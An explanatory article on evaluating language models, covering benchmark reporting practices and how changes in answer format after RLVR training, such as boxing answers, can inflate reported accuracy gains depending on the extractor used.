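Official guidance now covers much of this process. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft for independent evaluators. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

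The network advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, because total scores can hide problems such as formatting errors, and to categorize the failures systematically. It also recommends measuring the parts of an ability separately, or at least preventing one part from distorting the measurement of another. This advice supports measuring format separately from problem-solving, but it includes no rule for how a format error should affect the score.

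The most useful thing to publish is a table of counts for each model, since readers can use it to calculate whichever score they need. For P and Q it might look like this:

| Outcome | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in the required format | 700 | 640 |
| Wrong, in the required format | 260 | 160 |
| Right, with a format error | 20 | 110 |
| Wrong or conflicting answers, with a format error | 8 | 30 |
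| Finished without a final answer | 4 | 10 |
| Truncated before a final answer | 8 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The report should also include the following:

- **The main score.** State whether strict or lenient accuracy decides the ranking, why it suits the people who will use the result, and that the choice came before the results.
- **The prompt.** Print the answer instruction word for word and say which items the evaluator used to develop it. The network recommends keeping these separate from the items behind the final score.
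- **The scorer.** Publish the code or its exact version and settings, the rule for lenient credit, and the prompt of any judge model. The network allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do, but says that scoring should always be the same.
- **The model's settings.** Give the model version, provider, token limit, reasoning effort and sampling settings.
- **Retries and exclusions.** Say what triggered a retry, how many each model received, and how many responses each metric leaves out.
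- **Attempts.** Report the number of attempts per item and how they were combined, along with the compliance rate for single attempts.
- **Uncertainty.** Give a margin of error for each score and a paired one for each difference between models. Say whether it applies only to these items or also to similar ones.
- **The audit.** Report how many passes and failures people read for each model, how often they disagreed with the scorer, and how that changes the scores.
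- **The logs.** Keep every prompt, full response, stopping reason, extracted answer and verdict, including the judge model's output, so that someone else can score the same responses under a different rule.

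## Reading a gain after training when the answer format has also changed

A change in answer format can also distort a comparison of the same model before and after training. Many reasoning models go through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer against a key. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

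The program that gives the reward needs an extractor, just as a benchmark does. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), for example, prompts the model to box its final answer, and the reward program takes the answer from the box. Suppose a model solves the coin problem in all eight attempts but boxes its answer, 3/8, in only three. The mathematics is equally good in all eight, but only those three earn the reward, so training on these attempts teaches the model to use the box.

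If a similar extractor then scores the benchmark, accuracy rises. A reader who sees only the two accuracy figures may conclude that the model has become better at mathematics.

### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 problems before and after training.

| | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the box | 350 | 620 | 27 |
| Right answer in the box or stated in the text | 600 | 640 | 4 |

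Strict accuracy rises by 27 points and lenient accuracy by only 4. The other 23 points come from the format loss, which falls from 25 points to 2. In general,

gain in strict accuracy = gain in lenient accuracy + fall in format loss.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Zongye Lyu used this kind of split to measure how much of a gain depends on the extractor. The method needs no new training, only responses from a model before and after RLVR. Lyu read each response with an extractor *h*, copied from public evaluation or training code, and again with a common extractor *w*, which applies the same broad rules to both models. Then

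reported gain = acc(trained, *h*) − acc(base, *h*)

common gain = acc(trained, *w*) − acc(base, *w*)

**format gain** = reported gain − common gain

**format share** = format gain / reported gain

In the invented example, the format gain is 23 points and the format share is 85%. The share can exceed 100% if the trained model gives fewer correct answers than before but puts more of them in the box.

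Lyu's common extractor accepts an option letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on a line of its own, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, the response counts as wrong.

### What Lyu found

Lyu was mainly interested in gains outside the subject of the training. The models' training rewards had come mainly from mathematics, and researchers often take a gain on general multiple-choice questions as a sign that the learning carries over. Lyu tested this interpretation on up to 500 questions each from MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge.

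One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, correctly gives option B in a plain sentence, and the trained model gives the same letter in a box. An extractor that reads only the box marks the first response wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, the reported gain was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the common extractor on the same responses. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6-point reported gain.

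Lyu ran seven pairs of base and trained models. Four showed a clear gain on these benchmarks that the common extractor could read. These four gave 46 comparisons, each combining a pair, a benchmark, a prompt and an extractor. The average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average common gain was 4.0. The pooled format share, which is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, was 82% (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%).

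The gap arose because training changed where the models wrote their answers. In these four pairs, 29.5% of the base models' readable responses contained a box, compared with 66.9% of the trained models'. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both the base and trained models boxed nearly every answer, extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain.

The pooled share was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't request a format. Without a format request, the missed answers are scorer misses rather than format errors, except for the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose default system message asks for a box under both prompts.

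Lyu also checked the common extractor against language models that read whole responses. Two reader models read 2,720 responses without seeing the key or the name of the model that wrote each one, and a third settled their disagreements. Using their answers, the format share was 77%. Where the extractor had found an answer, theirs matched it 98.6% of the time. The reader models also found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the extractor had found none, and these answers were more often correct for the trained models.

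### How far the 82% applies

The 82% depends heavily on extractors that look in the box first. Two of them read only the box, and their format shares were 85% and 83%. The extractor from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code also takes letters from the text, and its share was 56%. In the ARC-Challenge example, the gain was only 1.0 point with that extractor, and scores fell by 1.8 points on the same responses with an extractor from OpenAI's evaluation code. The OpenAI extractor looks for an "Answer:" line, which Lyu's prompts did not request.

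The common extractor makes mistakes too. In that example, it found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56. Counting those 43 as correct would cut the common gain from 9.8 points to about 1, so almost the whole reported gain would be format gain. The language-model readers' results point the other way overall, because their 77% is lower than the extractor's 82%. Before running the readers, Lyu set a test of whether they agreed with the extractor. The result was inconclusive, and no person has read the responses.

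All four pairs come from one family of releases, SimpleRL, and have about 7 billion parameters. The three built on Qwen models account for 98.5% of the reported gain. Lyu also tested Qwen2.5-32B against a version trained with a different recipe, DAPO, and found a format share of 2.1% (95% confidence interval −18.5% to 19.9%). Almost all of that model's reported gain therefore remained under the common extractor. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training had little room to improve its formatting. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair can't show whether size, the training recipe or the base model caused the different result.

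Lyu did not split any published gain either. The prompts were new, and so was the use of box-first extractors on these benchmarks. SimpleRL-Zoo's developers used their own prompt and a script built on the Qwen2.5-Math code, which also reads letters in the text, so the 82% is not an estimate for their figures. A similar problem could still affect published results. Of 17 such results in recent releases, Lyu found that 13 came from reading generated text, one came from comparing probabilities, and three had no stated method.

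The prompt can also change the format share. In a pilot with one Qwen2.5-Math pair on MMLU, Lyu replaced the default system message with a different request for a boxed answer. The format share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the same pair and benchmark under the two main prompts. In 45% of the base model's responses in the pilot, the common extractor could not read an answer. Most of the gain came from stating an answer at all, which the format share does not include.

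These results show that format can account for most of a reported gain when a small model is scored with an extractor that favours boxed answers. They don't justify reducing gains reported elsewhere by 82%.

### Rewarding the format alone

In an earlier study, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several uninformative rewards, including one for the format of an answer whether or not the answer was right. In the version of 12 June 2025, they reported that the format reward raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13.8 points, nearly half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. An earlier version gave the gain from the format reward as 16.4 points, and the abstract of the February 2026 revision no longer gives a figure, so anyone citing the result should say which version it comes from.

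The revision still reports that random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, more than the format reward did. A large gain therefore need not come from correct answers or format. Shao and colleagues attribute it to a bias in the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code without running it. Gupta and Joshi describe two competing explanations and consider the question open. One is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other explanation is that stronger models can gain from random rewards whatever their family. In the original experiments, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or became worse.

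*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The format reward was 1 whenever the program could read a final answer, right or wrong. The table gives results in percent for training on 1,209 problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | MATH-500 responses with a box | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
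|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 60 | 6.7 | 17.6 |
| Readable answer | 65.0 | 94 | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| Correct answer | 73.6 | 100 | 17.1 | 35.9 |

The format reward raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 29.0 points, compared with 37.6 for the correct-answer reward. On the harder AIME problems, the gains were 1.6 and 10.4 points. Rewarding correct answers therefore improved scores more than rewarding format did, especially on difficult problems. Training on a single problem gave a similar result, with MATH-500 scores of 65.4% for the format reward and 72.8% for the correct-answer reward.

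Another check by Wang and colleagues contradicts the idea that about three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain was format gain in Lyu's sense. They asked a judge model whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. For the model trained on one problem with correct-answer rewards, the share of responses that did so rose from 35.8% to 74.6% according to the judge, while the ordinary scorer's figure rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. If the base model had been stating correct answers outside the box, the judge would have given it a much higher score than the ordinary scorer did.

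The likely explanation is that many of the base model's responses contained no answer. Up to about 40% of its responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can keep a model from reaching a final answer. One response broke down into repeating the word "Highlight". Rewarding readable answers can teach a model to finish its solutions, so more of them reach an answer that can be right.

An experiment with format-only rewards therefore includes any benefit from finishing solutions. Re-scoring saved responses misses this benefit because it finds only correct answers that the model had already stated. Finishing its solutions makes a model more useful, but the model may not have learned any more mathematics.

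### Whether the starting score was too low

A gain can look too large when researchers report too low a score for the base model. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that this had happened in several well-known papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the base-model scores in seven papers were lower than the official ones, and named answer format and parsing among the causes.

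The comparison can be unequal, because the official Qwen scores came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues accept that this is not fully fair, but argue that if training really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model with a few examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

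That is a sensible minimum, but examples can teach a model both the format and how to approach a problem. If a base model catches up when given examples, the gain from training may still not have come entirely from format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on two benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
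|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Base, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |

The examples almost eliminated the trained model's 36.4-point lead on GSM8K, but only reduced its lead on MATH-500 from 25.4 points to 16.2.

The choice of examples in the prompt also affects the measured gain. Wang and colleagues put a single solved problem in the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the same problem gave 79.2%. With the four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code, the untrained model reached only 59.2%. Someone who used that four-example score as the baseline would attribute 20 points to training instead of about 4.

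### What changes during training

Two studies from September 2026 measured strict and lenient accuracy before and after training. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu trained four small instruct models on GSM8K for 100 steps and told them to put the answer after a `####` marker. Du and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers inside tags or a box, and continued one run for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau. The format shares in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

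| Model | Study | Strict gain (points) | Lenient gain (points) | Format share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chang and colleagues | 64.3 | 4.6 | 93 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Chang and colleagues | 31.3 | 5.2 | 84 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Chang and colleagues | 19.8 | 4.1 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chang and colleagues | 13.9 | −0.2 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer training | Du and colleagues | 35.8 | 10.8 | 70 |

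Format changes accounted for most of the gain in strict accuracy in every row, but lenient accuracy also rose in four of the five. The lenient extractors could fall back on a number in the text, which might not be the model's final answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had two people independently judge 625 responses from three of their settings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict gain exceeded the human-judged gain by at least 33.9 points, more than half of the strict gain. The sample was too small to show whether the answers themselves had improved.

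The large format gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B partly reflects a poor prompt. The untrained model scored 11.1% under strict scoring. Rewording the request raised this to 54.4%, and adding one example raised it to 55.5%. With those prompts, the gain after training fell from 64.3 points to 20.1 and 16.8 respectively under strict scoring, while it stayed near 4 points under lenient scoring.

Changing the reward gave similar evidence. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers without requiring the marker, the average strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. When they asked for and rewarded the box, which Qwen models already use, the gain was 6.9 points. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points with both formats, because the strict extractors often failed to read its answers in either format before training. The format gain therefore depends on how well the base model already handles the required format.

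Du and colleagues also examined when the changes happened inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. Training most strengthened the features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and LaTeX markers. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Lenient accuracy improved more slowly, from 30.0% in the base model to 40.8% after the longer run.

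The researchers artificially increased these features in the untrained model to test whether they caused the early gain. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after a short training run. The share of responses with a properly marked answer rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% after the training run. Lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, but the margins of error were wide enough for that to be chance.

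Some of the remaining gain comes from solving problems more reliably. In another experiment, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one of them at least once in 64 attempts, but a single attempt was right only 23.5% of the time. Training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, which helps anyone who asks a question only once.

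### When the learned format gets in the way

Training on one format can make a model worse at using another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers in five separate runs, then asked each trained model to put its answers after `####` instead. Before training, 95.45% of the model's responses contained an answer in that form. After training, the share fell by 35 to 74 points in four runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. Nearly all the responses that left out the marker used a box instead. The same four runs also did worse under two other wordings of the request.

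A benchmark that asks for a boxed answer would not reveal that a model has learned to box its answers regardless of the instructions. If the benchmark asked for `####` and scored strictly, the trained model could appear to have lost mathematical ability when it had only kept boxing its answers. The Qwen3 model that CRISP trained for brevity showed the opposite change. It followed the "Answer:" instruction more often and lost credit under Math-Verify.

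Format can also improve while the answers get worse. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues trained a model to imitate two sets of worked solutions that were identical except for the final marker. The model learned to favour whichever marker it had seen, but its lenient accuracy fell from 69.95% to about 55% in both cases.

Even when a model puts the answer marker in the right place, the value after it may be wrong. Chang and colleagues tested a model on MATH-500 that had been trained on GSM8K to give its final answer after `####`. In 67 of 500 responses, it wrote the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the marker. One response derived −50 and then ended with `#### 50`. GSM8K answers are mostly plain positive numbers, so the model may have learned to put only that kind of value after the marker. An extractor that accepts an answer in either place would mark these responses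 correct.

### Gains from revising an answer

The same confusion can arise without training, when a model reviews its first answer and writes a second. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated questions on which both answers were readable from those on which only one was. If both answers are readable, a change from wrong to right is a change in the answer itself. If only the second is readable, the model may have stated the same answer more clearly.

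Revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions whose answers were readable both before and after revision. When Chen and colleagues kept the model's existing reasoning but forced it to end with an option letter, so that every answer was readable, the gain shrank to 5.3 points. Format therefore explains most of the original gain but perhaps not all of it, since forcing a model to choose a letter can also lead it to an answer it had not reached before.

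The prompt could even make revision look harmful. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-2B's GSM8K accuracy by 21.3 points with prompts that often led to truncation, but by only 1.7 points with repaired prompts and higher token limits. But some changes were real. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the 4B and 9B models improved slightly even when both answers were readable.

This item-by-item method can also compare a model before and after training. It shows which problems account for a gain, so a reader can check whether the trained model solved them differently or only presented the answer differently.

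### What to ask of a claimed gain

The most useful figure to look for is the share of the base model's responses in which the extractor found no answer. The format gain can't exceed this share, provided that the lenient scorer would read the same answer as the strict one wherever the strict one finds an answer. If the share is 10%, at most 10 points of the gain can come from making those responses readable, so a reported gain of 25 points would include at least 15 from other causes. If the share is 40%, all 25 points could come from format or from finishing more responses.

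A reader should then ask:

- Which extractor produced the score, and did the reward program look for answers in the same place? If so, training directly rewarded the format that the benchmark checks.
- How large is the gain when a second extractor reads the same saved responses? It should accept answers wherever either model tends to state them, and someone should check what it misses in each.
- How many responses from each model stopped without a final answer? The report should show this part of the gain separately.
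- How well does the base model do with a clearer instruction or a few worked examples? A trained model that only matches this score may still save the user some prompting, but the case for better reasoning is weak.
- Does the gain remain when the prompt asks for a different format? A large drop may mean that the model has learned a habit that will cause trouble in other software.
- Does it appear in other model families and on problems published after the base model? This helps to rule out memorized benchmarks and habits peculiar to one family, which re-scoring cannot detect.
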